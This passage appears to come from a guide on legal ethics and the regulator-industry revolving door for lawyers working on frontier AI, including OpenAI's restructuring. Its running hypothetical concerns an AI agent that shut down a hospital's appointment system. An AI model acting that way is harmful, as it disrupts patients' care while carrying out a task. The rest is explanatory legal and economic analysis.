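In a state with the ABA's version, the nonprofit could keep the case by screening the litigator, but it would be paying a sixth lawyer who couldn't help with perhaps its biggest lawsuit. The screen would also be hard to maintain in a small office where everyone shares files and overhears calls, and judges may consider more than whether a firm followed the procedure. A developer with dozens of lawyers and several outside firms can screen one newcomer much more easily.

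To reduce the damage, a nonprofit could refer the patients to an outside firm before the litigator arrives, though the litigator still couldn't help that firm. Imputation applies only to lawyers, so the nonprofit's researchers and lobbyists could keep campaigning about the incident as long as they didn't use the litigator's information. If the litigator later leaves without having shared any material secrets, the remaining lawyers can take on such cases again.

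### Entering and leaving government

Governments would struggle to recruit experienced lawyers under these rules, so Rule 1.11 is more lenient. At the attorney general's office, the litigator could not work on the hospital case unless both the office and the developer consented. Under the Model Rules, however, the litigator's conflict would not disqualify the other state lawyers.

California leaves that last question to the courts. In *City of Santa Barbara v. Superior Court* (2004), an appeals court let a city attorney's office continue with a case after it screened a lawyer who had come from the other side's firm. But in *City and County of San Francisco v. Cobra Solutions* (2006), the state's Supreme Court disqualified San Francisco's whole city attorney's office from suing a company because the city attorney had once represented the company and his staff answered to him. So a developer's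 former lawyer should cause few problems as a staff member in the attorney general's office, but as attorney general could get the whole office disqualified from suing the developer.

Lawyers leaving government face a broader ban. It covers any matter in which they took part "personally and substantially", and the State Bar of California notes that it applies even if the new client is not the government's opponent. If the litigator had investigated the hospital incident for the state and then joined the nonprofit, they would need the state's consent to sue the developer for the patients, even though both cases are against the developer. The nonprofit's other lawyers could bring the case if they screened the litigator from it and gave the state written notice. California allows this screening even for a lawyer who ran the state's case.

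Under Rule 1.11(c), a lawyer who read a developer's confidential records under a subpoena while working for the government may not later represent a private client against that developer in a matter where the records could materially harm it, even with consent. According to Bloomberg Law, the ABA has said that the rule also applies to current officials, such as lawyers with part-time public jobs.

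Government lawyers also face restrictions when looking for their next job. A lawyer personally and substantially involved in California's case against OpenAI, for example, may not negotiate for a job with OpenAI or the lawyers representing it in that case.

Drafting regulations restricts a lawyer's later work much less. A "matter" under the Model Rule has to involve a specific party, as a lawsuit, contract or investigation does. A regulation applies to everyone who fits its description, so a lawyer who drafts New York's rules on incident reports can usually advise a developer on following them the next year. According to the official comment, the rule is limited in this way partly because a ban covering every issue a lawyer had worked on would deter good lawyers from joining the government.

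California's definition of a "matter" is riskier for lawyers who write rules, because it also includes a decision focused on "a discrete and identifiable class of persons". Only a few companies count as large frontier developers under SB 53, so a court could plausibly treat a rule aimed at them as a matter.

Federal lawyers must also obey a criminal statute, 18 U.S.C. 207. The Congressional Research Service's *Post-Employment, “Revolving Door,” Laws* (2012) explains that federal laws of this kind mostly restrict lobbying and advocacy directed at current officials, rather than the new job itself. A former FTC lawyer who investigated a developer may never try to influence a federal agency or court about that investigation on the developer's behalf. If the lawyer didn't work on the investigation but had official responsibility for it during their final year, the ban lasts two years. Senior officials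 also may not lobby their old agency on any matter for a year after leaving. The statute's main bans would allow the former FTC lawyer to advise the developer behind the scenes, but Rule 1.11 would prohibit it.

The D.C. Bar notes in an ethics opinion that section 207 expressly includes rulemaking in its definition of a "particular matter". But the lifetime ban covers only matters that involved specific parties, so it rarely affects someone who worked on a general rule.

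California has its own statute for state employees, including the attorney general's staff. They may never accept pay to represent or advise anyone else in a proceeding they worked on for the state. For a year after leaving, those who helped make government decisions also may not accept pay to lobby their old office about regulations, legislation or contracts.

For two years after leaving, former EU staff, including those of the AI Office, must report any new job before taking it. Their institution can forbid a job that relates to their last three years of work and conflicts with the institution's interests. Senior staff normally can't lobby their former institution for 12 months. Britain's Business Appointment Rules require civil servants to seek approval for certain jobs for one or two years after leaving, depending on seniority, and can impose a waiting period or a lobbying ban. A former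 official who ignores these rules risks mainly embarrassment, because they aren't a criminal law like section 207.

### The six possible moves

The table below applies the American rules to the hospital incident. In each case, the lawyer's first job included a leading role in handling the incident for the developer that caused it, the state that investigated it, or the patients.

| Move | What the lawyer may not do | How long | New colleagues |
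|---|---|---|---|
| Developer to regulator | Work on the state's case | Permanently, unless the state and the developer consent | Can usually continue |
| Developer to advocate | Represent the patients | Permanently, unless the developer consents | Barred, unless local rules allow a screen |
| Regulator to developer | Defend the developer over the incident | Permanently, unless the state consents; a separate lobbying ban lasts a year in California | Can continue with a screen |
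| Regulator to advocate | Represent the patients | Permanently, unless the state consents; no consent frees a lawyer who saw usable secret files | Can continue with a screen |
| Advocate to developer | Defend the developer against the patients | Permanently, unless the patients consent | Barred, unless local rules allow a screen |
| Advocate to regulator | Work on the state's case | Permanently, unless the state consents, and the patients too if the state's position is against their interests | Can usually continue |

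These bans matter only while the incident, or a closely related one, is still in dispute. In every row of the table, the duty to keep secrets continues after the dispute ends.

An advocate who has worked mostly on legislation can change employers most freely. A lawyer who spent three years drafting bills for a nonprofit has only one former client, the nonprofit. That work is unlikely to be related to defending a developer in a lawsuit, though the developer may still not want to hire them.

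### What an employer can ask a lawyer to sign

Lawyers have one advantage over engineers when they leave an employer. Rule 5.6 bars agreements that restrict a lawyer's right to practise after a job ends, except those tied to retirement benefits. So a developer can't make its counsel promise never to work for a competitor, a regulator or a plaintiff. The lawyer still owes the developer the duties owed to any former client, but the developer can't add to them by contract.

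Under a comment in D.C. Bar's *Rule 5.6* (2025), a substantial financial penalty on a lawyer who competes after leaving may also break the rule. A share plan that took back vested (already earned) shares from a lawyer for joining a rival's legal department would therefore be open to challenge. A comment in the version that took effect in September 2025 also discourages lawyers from accepting limits on which clients they can represent in future if those limits would unduly interfere with public service.

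Rule 5.6 applies less clearly to a non-disparagement term, which is a promise not to criticise the company. A term that stopped a lawyer from criticising the developer in court for a new client would probably break the rule, but one that only stopped them from writing op-eds might not. Confidentiality already prevents a former company lawyer from revealing what they saw inside, so a non-disparagement term mainly bans criticism based on public facts. An advocate's job consists largely of such criticism.

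OpenAI used these terms until May 2024, when Vox reported that the company had asked departing employees to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement, which also barred them from mentioning that the agreement existed. Those who refused could lose their vested equity. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who refused, said he had expected to lose equity that made up about 85% of his family's net worth. Sam Altman apologised and said the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity. Within days, OpenAI told former employees that it would not do so and released most of them from the non-disparagement agreement.

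A lawyer considering a developer's offer should ask for the exit documents and the share plan before accepting. The share plan may let the company decide which former employees can join the share sales it arranges for staff. That power could discourage former employees from criticizing the company even if they never signed a non-disparagement agreement.

### Shares in a developer

Shares can create a conflict while the lawyer still works for the company. If the litigator holds $2 million of its stock and expects a safety delay to cut the price by 10%, recommending the delay would cost them $200,000. Under the comments reproduced by ACC, a lawyer who accepts an interest in a client's business as payment must comply with Rule 1.8(a). The terms must be fair and fully disclosed in writing, and the client must have a chance to consult an independent lawyer and must consent in a signed document.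 It is less clear how strictly this applies to an employee's standard share plan. The company's consent protects only the company, because people outside it who would benefit from the delay have no say in how it pays its lawyers.

The consequences are more serious in federal government. Under 18 U.S.C. 208, an official commits a crime by working personally and substantially on a particular matter that would directly and predictably affect their own finances, or those of their spouse or minor child. Rulemaking counts as a particular matter if it focuses on an identifiable group such as AI developers. A lawyer who owns a developer's shares could therefore be unable to help write an AI rule while in government, but be free to advise on it after leaving. In a case against one developer, owning shares in a rival might also be a problem if the case would predictably help the rival.

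Federal regulations exempt small holdings of publicly traded stock. The limit has long been $15,000 for a company that is a party to the matter. Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 in November 2026, and at that price the limit covers 134 shares. Someone who has worked there for several years is likely to own far more.

An official with a larger holding can stay out of the matter (recusal), sell the shares (divestiture) or ask for a waiver. Recusal works if only a small part of the job involves the developer. But a lawyer hired to regulate frontier AI would have little left to do if they had to avoid both their former employer's cases and any rule that affects it. Federal ethics rules usually keep new employees off cases involving their last employer for a year, even if they own no shares.

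A lawyer who sells $1 million of shares that cost almost nothing could owe up to about $238,000 in federal tax on the gain. Federal executive-branch employees who have to sell can ask for a certificate of divestiture before they do. If they get one and put the proceeds into US government bonds or diversified funds within 60 days, they owe the tax only when they sell those investments. The certificate doesn't defer the ordinary income tax that people often pay when their shares vest or they exercise options.

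State employees can't get this deferral. California disqualifies officials from decisions that would materially affect a company in which they have invested at least $2,000. A litigator who joins the state attorney general's office may therefore have to choose between a large tax bill and staying out of the cases they came to work on.

Unvested shares usually disappear when an employee leaves, so they cost the lawyer money but create no conflict of interest afterwards. A lawyer with a four-year grant who leaves after two years might give up half of it. Vested shares that can't be sold are a worse problem for a lawyer who becomes a regulator, because the lawyer has to recuse or get a waiver until they can be sold. Private companies often restrict sales, and underwriters commonly bar employees from selling for up to six months after a public offering. Options can lead to the same problem, because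 many plans give a departing employee only about 90 days to buy the shares or lose them.

No equivalent of section 208 applies to an advocate, but under Rule 1.7 an advocate who sues a company while owning its stock may need the client's informed consent, because winning would cost the advocate money. This kind of personal conflict doesn't usually extend to the nonprofit's other lawyers. If the company's restrictions allow a transfer, the advocate can give the shares to charity, which generally avoids tax on the gain. Keeping shares in the defendant's rival could be more embarrassing, because the defendant would say that the opposing lawyer was profiting from the lawsuit.

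### Whether to learn inside a company first

A safety-motivated lawyer might plan to spend a few years at a developer, learn how it works and then use that knowledge at a regulator or nonprofit. The rules allow the lawyer to use general skills in the new job. Someone who has handled incidents knows what monitoring logs contain, who normally reads them and which vague answers a company gives to avoid producing them. This knowledge would make the lawyer much better at writing a subpoena to a different developer.

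The knowledge is hardest to use against the company where the lawyer gained it. Suppose the litigator knows that the old employer keeps a private list of every safety test it has skipped. They can't tell the state's lawyers to ask for that list, even if a well-written subpoena would have covered it anyway. They also can't work on the hospital case, where their knowledge would be most valuable. A lawyer with only a minor part in the company's response would face fewer limits, but would also have learned less.

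Being unable to oppose a former client limits a lawyer more in frontier AI than in most industries, because there are only a few large developers and much of the work outside them is about one or more of those companies. When four nonprofits sued five developers in November 2026, a lawyer who had handled a related testing incident at any of the five might have had to stay out of the whole case.

An engineer leaving a developer can often bring along more specific knowledge than a lawyer can, because engineers have no professional duty of confidentiality. A policy job at a developer that involves no legal advice might give a lawyer similar freedom, but a policy job in government would not. In California, a former government lawyer must protect information learned in a policy or administrative post as strictly as information learned while giving legal advice.

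The plan works best for a lawyer who moves from a developer to a government office that writes rules. Drafting a general rule on incident reports mostly requires knowing how developers work, and it usually doesn't count as switching sides in a matter. The lawyer would still have to sell any shares and keep the old company's secrets. A small nonprofit that litigates benefits least from the plan. Before making an offer, it should ask the lawyer for a list of the disputes they worked on, without confidential details.

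## What the revolving door does to enforcement

The rules on changing employers limit what a lawyer does after a move much more than what the lawyer does before it. A state lawyer who hopes to join a developer in three years still has to decide today how hard to press it, and nobody may ever find out whether that hope affected the decision. Critics of the revolving door, the movement of staff between regulators and the companies they regulate, usually assume that it makes regulators lenient. Economists have tested this on securities lawyers, bank regulators and patent examiners, with conflicting results.

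### What a future job might do

Suppose the litigator takes the attorney general's offer and investigates the developer whose AI agent shut down a hospital's appointment system. A job at that developer, or at a law firm that defends it, would pay much more. Wanting such a job could change the litigator's work in several ways.

People often worry that the litigator would go easy on the company, for example by accepting a vague promise in a settlement so that the company's lawyers think well of them. Economists call this "rent seeking" or a "quid pro quo", though it doesn't require an actual deal. If it is common, regulators who later move to industry should have been more lenient than those who stay, especially towards their future employers.

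The revolving door could also make enforcement tougher. Law firms that defend developers want people who know how the state builds a case, and regulators can best prove they know this by building good cases themselves. Under this "human capital" theory, regulators who leave should have been tougher than those who stay, particularly if they join firms that need their expertise.

The law professor Wentong Zheng added that regulators might try to increase demand for the expertise they will later sell. Someone who writes a complicated rule understands it better than almost anyone else. A requirement to "report any unauthorised access within 72 hours" gives outside lawyers little to do, while a requirement of "proportionate notification" that lists nine factors could keep them busy for years. Zheng's theory predicts wider powers, higher penalties and flexible standards instead of clear rules,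 all of which could look like admirable toughness to outsiders.

Lawyers also move from developers to regulators. They know which records to ask for, but may have absorbed their former employer's view of which risks are normal.

### Che's model

Che (1995), in *Revolving Doors and the Optimal Tolerance for Agency Collusion*, used a mathematical model to show why a government might want to let regulators move to industry jobs. A regulator on a fixed salary gains little from extra effort, but the chance of an industry job can give them a reason to work harder. The skills they learn to impress the industry may also make them better at regulating it, and regulating aggressively shows a future employer that they are good at the work.

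Che's third argument is that some collusion can help the government. A regulator who hopes to sell their silence has a reason to look harder for violations, and may end up reporting them if the deal falls through. Suppose an honest but idle inspector finds 20 out of 100 violations and reports them all, while a corrupt one searches harder, finds 60 and sells silence on half. The government hears about 30 from the corrupt inspector. This comparison covers only reported violations, not the effects of corruption on public trust or on the honest inspectors who watch it happen. But it shows that banning every possible favour could also reduce inspectors' effort.

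The first two arguments depend on why employers hire regulators. Ambitious regulators will build strong cases if law firms hire them for their skill, but they will do better to spend their time making friends at the agency if firms hire them for their connections there.

### Lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission

The study closest to the litigator's position, *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?* (deHaan, Koh and colleagues, 2014), traced the careers of 336 SEC trial lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about false accounting between 1990 and 2007. By 2011, about 31% had left for private law firms, 11% had gone elsewhere and 58% were still at the SEC.

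The researchers looked at how much money the SEC collected, whether prosecutors also brought criminal proceedings, and whether the SEC charged the chief executive personally. Counting wins would have shown little, because 93% of the cases settled. Charging a chief executive is a good test of nerve because it antagonizes someone influential and usually means a harder fight.

Lawyers who left for law firms got much the same results as other lawyers, except that they collected more in cases where the SEC collected anything. The difference was clearer among those who joined firms that often defended clients against the SEC. The researchers scored each lawyer by how many times the new firm appeared for the defense in their cases. Moving from the middle of the range to the 75th percentile on that score was associated with 28% higher damages, a 6.8% higher likelihood of criminal proceedings and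 a 7.4% higher likelihood of a charge against the chief executive. These results fit the human capital theory well.

Better lawyers might both win more cases and get better job offers. deHaan and colleagues tried to control for this using experience, education at a leading law school and each lawyer's estimated chance of leaving. The result held, though these are rough measures of talent. The explanation may not matter much to the public, because the SEC's enforcement was tougher either way.

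Some of their other results fit the theory of favours:

- Among lawyers who left for specialist firms, those based at the Washington headquarters were less likely to have had criminal proceedings alongside their cases.
- Defence firms that employed more former SEC lawyers got lower damages for their clients.
- Lawyers in their last year were less likely to charge the chief executive, although 15 lawyers whose early and late cases the researchers could compare showed no clear change.

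The study has a large gap, which the researchers acknowledge. The SEC doesn't publish the investigations it drops, so the data would not include a lawyer who did a future employer's client the biggest possible favour by never bringing the case. The researchers looked for indirect signs of this in cases with heavy press coverage, where the SEC had little choice about suing, and found none. Michael Smallberg of the Project on Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, told The New York Times that he didn't dispute the findings, but that his group had found contacts between current and former SEC staff long before any case reached litigation.

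The study also provides little evidence about senior officials. In *Revolving Elites*, Cox and Thomas (2019) call the research on SEC enforcement staff inconclusive and point to a different risk of capture (a regulator coming to serve the industry instead of the public). According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025), that risk is the cultural bias that division heads can bring to the SEC. A division head who thinks like a defence lawyer can do more damage than a trial lawyer who wants to become one, because the head decides which cases to pursue.

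### Bank regulators and the companies that hire them

Two studies of finance also found little sign of favours, but neither is about lawyers. Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, collected 34,064 online CVs of people who had worked for American bank regulators. They reasoned that if banks reward leniency with jobs, fewer staff should leave regulators for industry when enforcement is strict. Instead, more left, and more people joined the regulators too. The study compared states as well as years, so the national economy alone doesn't explain the pattern.

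Lucca and colleagues thought this fitted a "regulatory schooling" theory, in which people learn the rules in government and then earn more because they know them. They acknowledged that the test could prove little. A state might have strict enforcement overall while one examiner quietly helped one bank, and staff movements can't show whether the rules were needlessly complicated.

The study found that agencies have trouble keeping staff and that better-educated staff left sooner. About 88% of regulators who started in 1988 stayed at least three years, compared with 64% of those who started two decades later.

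In *The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators* (2017), Shive and Forster studied financial firms that hired former regulators as executives between 2001 and 2015. In the quarter after a hire, firm-specific share-price volatility fell by about 7.5% of its average. Firms also borrowed less relative to their size. The researchers found little evidence of lighter enforcement or lower fines in the two years before and after the hire. Since they could see only public enforcement, they concluded that any favours were "not flagrant".

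A former regulator may therefore make a company safer, which matters to a government litigator who might later join an AI developer. But the firms may have already decided to become safer, perhaps because a regulator told them to, and then hired someone to help. The study doesn't separate these explanations very well, and a less volatile share price is weak evidence that a developer's AI models are safer.

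### Patent examiners

The strongest evidence of favours comes from the US Patent and Trademark Office. Its examiners decide whether an invention deserves a patent, and many later join the law firms that file the applications. Examiners need a relevant technical degree but not a law degree, so most of this evidence isn't about lawyers either, although some examiners later practise law.

Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, matched about a million patent applications to the examiners who decided them and to the firms that later hired those examiners. Examiners granted 12.6% to 17.6% more patents to the firm that later hired them than to other firms. The lower figure comes from comparing the same examiner's decisions across firms and adjusting for how often each firm won patents from other examiners, so it can't be explained by examiners who were generous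 to all applicants or firms that filed unusually good applications.

The examiners also seem to have favoured other potential employers. They were more lenient to firms in the same postal district as their future employer, by about five percentage points in the strictest comparison. The effect on future employers was larger in years when firms were hiring. Examiners who later left, unlike those who stayed, were more generous to firms near the university where they had studied. Later inventors cited the patents they granted to future employers 21% to 27% less often, which suggests that the office should have refused some of them.

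Tabakovic and Wollmann point out that a tacit understanding or a social norm would produce the same pattern as an explicit deal, and they don't claim that anyone made a deal. They also warn against concluding that government should ban such moves, because a ban could discourage talented people from becoming examiners, and the prospect of moving may make examiners work harder.

### Why the results differ

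An SEC trial lawyer and a patent examiner may both hope for a job at a law firm, but they impress firms in different ways. The trial lawyer works in public against skilled opponents, so the firms that specialise in defending companies can see who is good. Being tough in one case doesn't hurt most of those firms and may bring them clients. The examiner has no opponent arguing for refusal, and can please the firm that filed an application by granting it. Refusing it annoys the firm and shows little skill. Supervisors are supposed to check junior examiners' work, but Tabakovic and Wollmann describe the supervisors' approval as mostly a "rubber stamp".

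The studies also made different comparisons. The patent study compared how the same person treated a future employer and everyone else. The SEC study could compare leavers only with other lawyers, because none of the SEC lawyers joined a firm that had opposed them in one of the cases studied. It could therefore miss a favour to one firm by a lawyer who was tough on average.

Evidence on writing rules is thinner and more confusing. Duchin, Kalmenovitz and Wang found that senior regulators who move between government and industry oversee more rules and more complex ones, and issue more enforcement actions, than those who don't move. This fits both Zheng's theory and the human capital theory. But other economists noticed that many federal employees keep their salaries just below the threshold for tighter limits on later jobs. In powerful agencies that deal with high-paying industries, nearly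 a third of regulators seemed to do this, and regulators who moved to industry issued fewer rules, with lower costs for companies. Nobody has reconciled these findings convincingly.

A lawsuit like California's against OpenAI resembles the SEC's cases. The complaint is public, journalists read it, and OpenAI's lawyers will attack every weak point. A state lawyer who wants to work for a defence firm later has good reason to do well. Deciding whether a developer's incident report deserves a follow-up is more like examining a patent. Those reports are confidential, so if a lawyer closes the file on a report with too little detail, no outsider can object.

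Developers' job advertisements suggest that a reputation for toughness won't always help a state lawyer get hired. Anthropic wants regulatory counsel with non-contentious experience, so being known as a fierce opponent would be of little use to a lawyer who wanted that post. A reputation for building strong cases would help more with its investigations job. Moving in-house also differs from the move most of the SEC lawyers made, to law firms with many clients, because an in-house lawyer works for the company that the state may have just investigated.

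The effect on enforcement also depends on whether government lawyers can move to firms that sue the industry. ProMarket reports that SEC lawyers don't move to the leading firms that sue companies for investors, but that government lawyers do move to plaintiffs' firms in environmental and civil rights law. If AI law develops like those two fields, a state lawyer could also earn a good living by suing developers, and would have less reason to please them.

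### Moves between developers and government

The best-known moves in AI so far tell us very little about enforcement lawyers.

| Person | Earlier role | Later role | Law degree | Legal job after the move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elizabeth Kelly | Director of the US AI Safety Institute | Anthropic, leading work on beneficial uses of its models | Yes | No |
| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | California Supreme Court justice, then co-leader of the governor's expert group on AI | Trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Yes | No |
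| Dean Ball | White House adviser on AI | OpenAI, head of Strategic Futures | No | No |
| Paul Christiano | OpenAI researcher, then head of a research nonprofit | US AI Safety Institute, head of AI safety | No | No |
| Geoffrey Irving | Researcher at OpenAI and Google DeepMind | Senior research post at Britain's AI institute | No | No |

Kelly's institute had agreements to test models from Anthropic and OpenAI, but it couldn't fine either company or block a release. Cuéllar left the court in 2021, then helped lead the group whose report became the basis for SB 53, though the group only gave advice. He became a trustee in 2026 but didn't join Anthropic's staff.

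Ball's case has attracted the most criticism. He was the main author of the federal government's AI Action Plan while at the White House, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Brings In Ex-Trump AI Advisor Dean Ball*. *Two Drinks with. . . The Trump Adviser Headed to OpenAI* (Page, 2026) reports that he spent much of 2025 advising the White House and then joined the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. He joined OpenAI on 6 July 2026 to lead a small policy team, and reports to Jason Kwon. The team's subjects include catastrophic risk and relations between developers and governments.

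*AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026), a series by the campaign group Revolving Door Project, includes Ball. His career fits the pattern the group campaigns against, but the order of his jobs doesn't show that he wrote federal policy with OpenAI in mind. OpenAI had an obvious reason to want someone who understood that policy, whatever it contained.

Christiano and Irving moved the other way, into government, and brought technical knowledge that few civil servants had. Christiano had left OpenAI about three years before he joined the institute, and worked at a nonprofit in between.

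Nobody in the table went from investigating a developer to defending one, or the reverse. The state teams now working on AI cases are the best place to look for such moves, but most are too new for many of their lawyers to have left.

### Capture against expertise

Sheila Bair, who ran one of the main bank regulators during the 2008 financial crisis, has called for a lifetime ban on regulators working for institutions they have regulated. PBS contrasts her view with that of Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, who aren't convinced that the revolving door is what makes regulation ineffective.

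Bair's side has a good argument that doesn't depend on proving corruption. The people who know most about a regulator's weaknesses may end up working for the companies it regulates, even if they were fair while in office. *Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies*, by Emery and Faccio, finds that companies also win more government contracts after hiring recent regulators, although the new staff's knowledge could explain that as well as favours could. AI developers also sell to the governments that regulate them. If the public sees officials leave for large stock grants, it may stop trusting even good decisions.

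The best argument for the revolving door is that the state needs people who understand the technology, and most of them work for developers. Few of them would accept a public salary for a few years if they could never go back to industry.

A lifetime ban would also limit careers more in AI than in banking. A bank examiner who can't work for one bank has thousands of others to choose from, but a lawyer who has investigated all the leading developers would have almost none left. The government might then attract mainly lawyers whom no developer would hire and lawyers who never wanted to leave. Recruiting the second group would be excellent if there were enough of them.

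Evidence on regulators hired from industry is limited but fairly reassuring. In a smaller sample, deHaan and colleagues found no systematic difference between SEC lawyers who had come from private firms and those who had not. McCombs School of Business' *When Regulators Hire Industry Experts, Does That Sharpen Oversight — or Soften It?* reports that favouritism towards a former employer fades over time. If so, keeping new recruits away from their old employer for a year or two makes more sense than refusing to hire them.

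On balance, the case for letting people move is stronger for those who litigate in public than for those who make decisions about individual companies out of public view. A state could let trial lawyers leave fairly freely but require a longer wait for anyone who alone decides whether an incident report is good enough. It should be most careful with the leaders who decide which cases to bring.

### What an individual lawyer can promise

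The litigator needn't refuse the attorney general's job for fear that wanting a developer's salary later will make them lenient. The only one of these studies that followed enforcement lawyers mostly suggests the opposite. But an average over 336 lawyers doesn't predict how any one of them will behave. People are also poor judges of their own motives, and the patent examiners may well have thought they were being fair.

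Recusal deals with the most specific worry. If the litigator now hopes to work for a particular developer, they can ask a colleague to handle decisions about it. As with recusal over shares in a developer, this works only if it leaves the litigator enough to do. Somebody who would happily work for any developer can't recuse themselves from decisions about all of them.

A promise not to discuss jobs during a case is easier to keep. Conflict rules already forbid some of these talks, but the litigator could refuse to discuss jobs with any developer the office is investigating, or with the law firms defending it, until the matter is over. They could also tell a supervisor whenever a recruiter approaches them. The promise would prevent a bargain, and a critic could later use the dates to check whether the litigator had kept it. It wouldn't remove the hope of a job, though, and the patent examiners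 favoured nearby firms that never hired them.

A waiting period weakens that hope by delaying the reward. On joining the office, the litigator might say that for two years after leaving they won't work for a developer they have investigated, or for its outside lawyers. Contacts at the agency lose value as people move on, while skill lasts longer, so an employer who still wants to hire them after two years is more likely to be paying for skill.

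The promise should cover advice as well as appearances. Robert Khuzami, a former head of enforcement at the SEC, couldn't personally appear before the agency for a year after he left for a law firm, but POGO's *Former SEC Enforcer Joins Major Law Firm* points out that he could still advise colleagues and their clients behind the scenes. The litigator should probably make the promise as a public statement of intent rather than in an employment contract, where it might violate the professional rule against restricting a lawyer's later practice.

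Longer waits may not help much. According to a study of salaries just below the federal threshold, doubling the length of the restrictions would reduce the distortion by only an estimated 2.7% and would deter a few more people from public service. A voluntary promise is even weaker, since nobody can enforce it and the litigator may need the money.

None of these promises removes a regulator's incentive to make rules complicated, because any company that needs advice on the rules can provide the reward. The litigator could ask an engineer and a lawyer from outside the industry to read a draft and mark each clause they would cut. Some complexity is necessary, as the difficulty of defining a reportable AI incident shows, so for each clause the drafter should be able to name a real case it is meant to catch.

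The most useful safeguard for quiet decisions is a second reader. Before closing a file on a developer, the litigator could write half a page explaining why and ask a colleague who doesn't plan to leave government to sign it. This takes perhaps an hour and gives the office a record of the kind of decision the SEC study couldn't measure.

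## How much difference one more lawyer makes

OpenAI's restructuring is the clearest case so far of company lawyers, government lawyers and advocates all working on the same decision about AI. It began in December 2024, when OpenAI published its first plan, and ended in October 2025, when two attorneys general agreed not to oppose a revised version.

### OpenAI's first plan

OpenAI's founders set it up in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that outperforms people at most valuable work, benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it added a for-profit business that the nonprofit managed directly.

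In December 2024, OpenAI proposed turning its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose. The new company would run all of OpenAI's operations. The nonprofit would own a minority of the shares and fund charitable work in health care, education and science.

The attorneys general of California and Delaware could block OpenAI's plan. California's supervises charities that hold assets in the state. Delaware's, Kathy Jennings, represents the people a nonprofit is supposed to benefit, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Jennings opened a review on 9 October 2024, after news of the plan but before OpenAI published it. She hired outside lawyers and a financial adviser,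 Moelis, to help.

Advocates soon joined in. In December 2024, Encode filed an amicus brief supporting Elon Musk's request for a court order to stop the change. In April 2025, a coalition called Not For Private Gain, whose organisers included lawyers from Encode and Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), published an open letter urging the two attorneys general to intervene.

On 5 May, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all. It said it had listened to civic leaders and the offices of both attorneys general. Tyler Whitmer, LASST's founder and a former partner at the law firm Quinn Emanuel, disagreed with the many people who thought the advocates had won. He explained why in 80,000 Hours' *Don't believe OpenAI's "nonprofit" spin*, as the coalition sent the attorneys general a second letter.

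Under the old structure, the nonprofit could stop the company from releasing an unsafe model. Under the May plan, it might only be able to replace the company's directors, and the new directors would have the same legal duty to weigh safety against profit. The attorneys general might also lose their power to intervene, because they supervise charities and not ordinary companies. Whitmer pointed out that no shareholder in any reported case had successfully sued to enforce a Delaware public benefit corporation's mission.

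### What the attorneys general obtained

The final agreements are dated 27 and 28 October 2025. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) counts 20 concessions in them and compares the result with both the old structure and the first plan. The table below gives the main points.

| Subject | Old structure | December 2024 plan | October 2025 outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit's control | Managed the business directly | None beyond a minority shareholder's | Appoints the company's directors and approves safety decisions |
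| Mission ranks above profit | Yes | No | Only on safety and security |
| Nonprofit's right to govern AGI | Yes | No | No, apart from its safety powers |
| Nonprofit's financial stake | About 2%, plus all profits above a cap | Reportedly 9% to 19% | 26%, plus a right to more shares if the price rises tenfold |
| Attorneys general's oversight | Yes | Almost none | Covers the nonprofit's remaining powers and the agreements |

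The California agreement (California Attorney General, 2025) contains the two most important terms. On safety and security, the company's board must "consider only the Mission" and may not consider shareholders' financial interests. The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can also require safeguards, "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems". It can do so even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release, so the company can't cite those thresholds, its most obvious excuse, to ignore the committee.

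Other terms help the state check what OpenAI is doing. Senior executives must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter. OpenAI must give 21 days' notice before a change of control or mission, and pay for experts to review it. Disputes go to a San Francisco court, and neither party can end the agreement alone.

Some of the drafting is much weaker. OpenAI promises to "continue to undertake measures to mitigate risks to teens" but names no measure, so a judge would struggle to tell whether it had broken the promise. Directors who sit on both boards must take annual training on their duty to put the mission first, but the company's own chief compliance officer helps provide that training. The committee's power to approve safety decisions must be "consistent with current practice", which depends partly on a board resolution from September 2024 that OpenAI had not published.

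Elizabeth Kim, a senior assistant attorney general, signed for California, and Renny Hwang, a deputy general counsel, signed for OpenAI. One careful lawyer on either side could have changed any of these clauses, though the public doesn't know who proposed which.

### What the public lost

Not For Private Gain called the outcome a substantial improvement on the first plan but still contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission. The nonprofit lost direct management of the business and the right to govern AGI, which the coalition called "a poignant loss". Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology no longer exclude AGI. The rule that the mission comes first doesn't cover lobbying. Other shareholders can remove directors by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the board in any year.

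It is harder to say whether the nonprofit lost money. Its 26% stake was worth about $130 billion, which implies a company value of $500 billion. At that value, a 9% to 19% stake would have been worth $45 billion to $95 billion. But the nonprofit also gave up its claim to all profits above the old cap, and nobody outside OpenAI can value that claim without knowing the cap's terms. The coalition also worried that the nonprofit has a reason to prefer speed to caution, because it is entitled to extra shares if the share price rises tenfold within 15 years.

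OpenAI described the change more favourably, saying the nonprofit could become the largest long-term beneficiary of the company's success. Its lawyers later argued in court that OpenAI had to restructure to compete with Google DeepMind. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, says the attorneys general helped strengthen its governance.

Zico Kolter, the computer scientist who chairs the safety committee, said the agreements largely confirmed the committee's existing powers, according to The Independent's *Who is Zico Kolter?*. On that point, the lawyers gained little compared with the old structure but a great deal compared with the December plan, which gave the nonprofit no say over safety. Any estimate of what they achieved depends on whether the old structure would otherwise have stayed in place or the December plan would have gone ahead.

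### Whether the safety committee has used its powers

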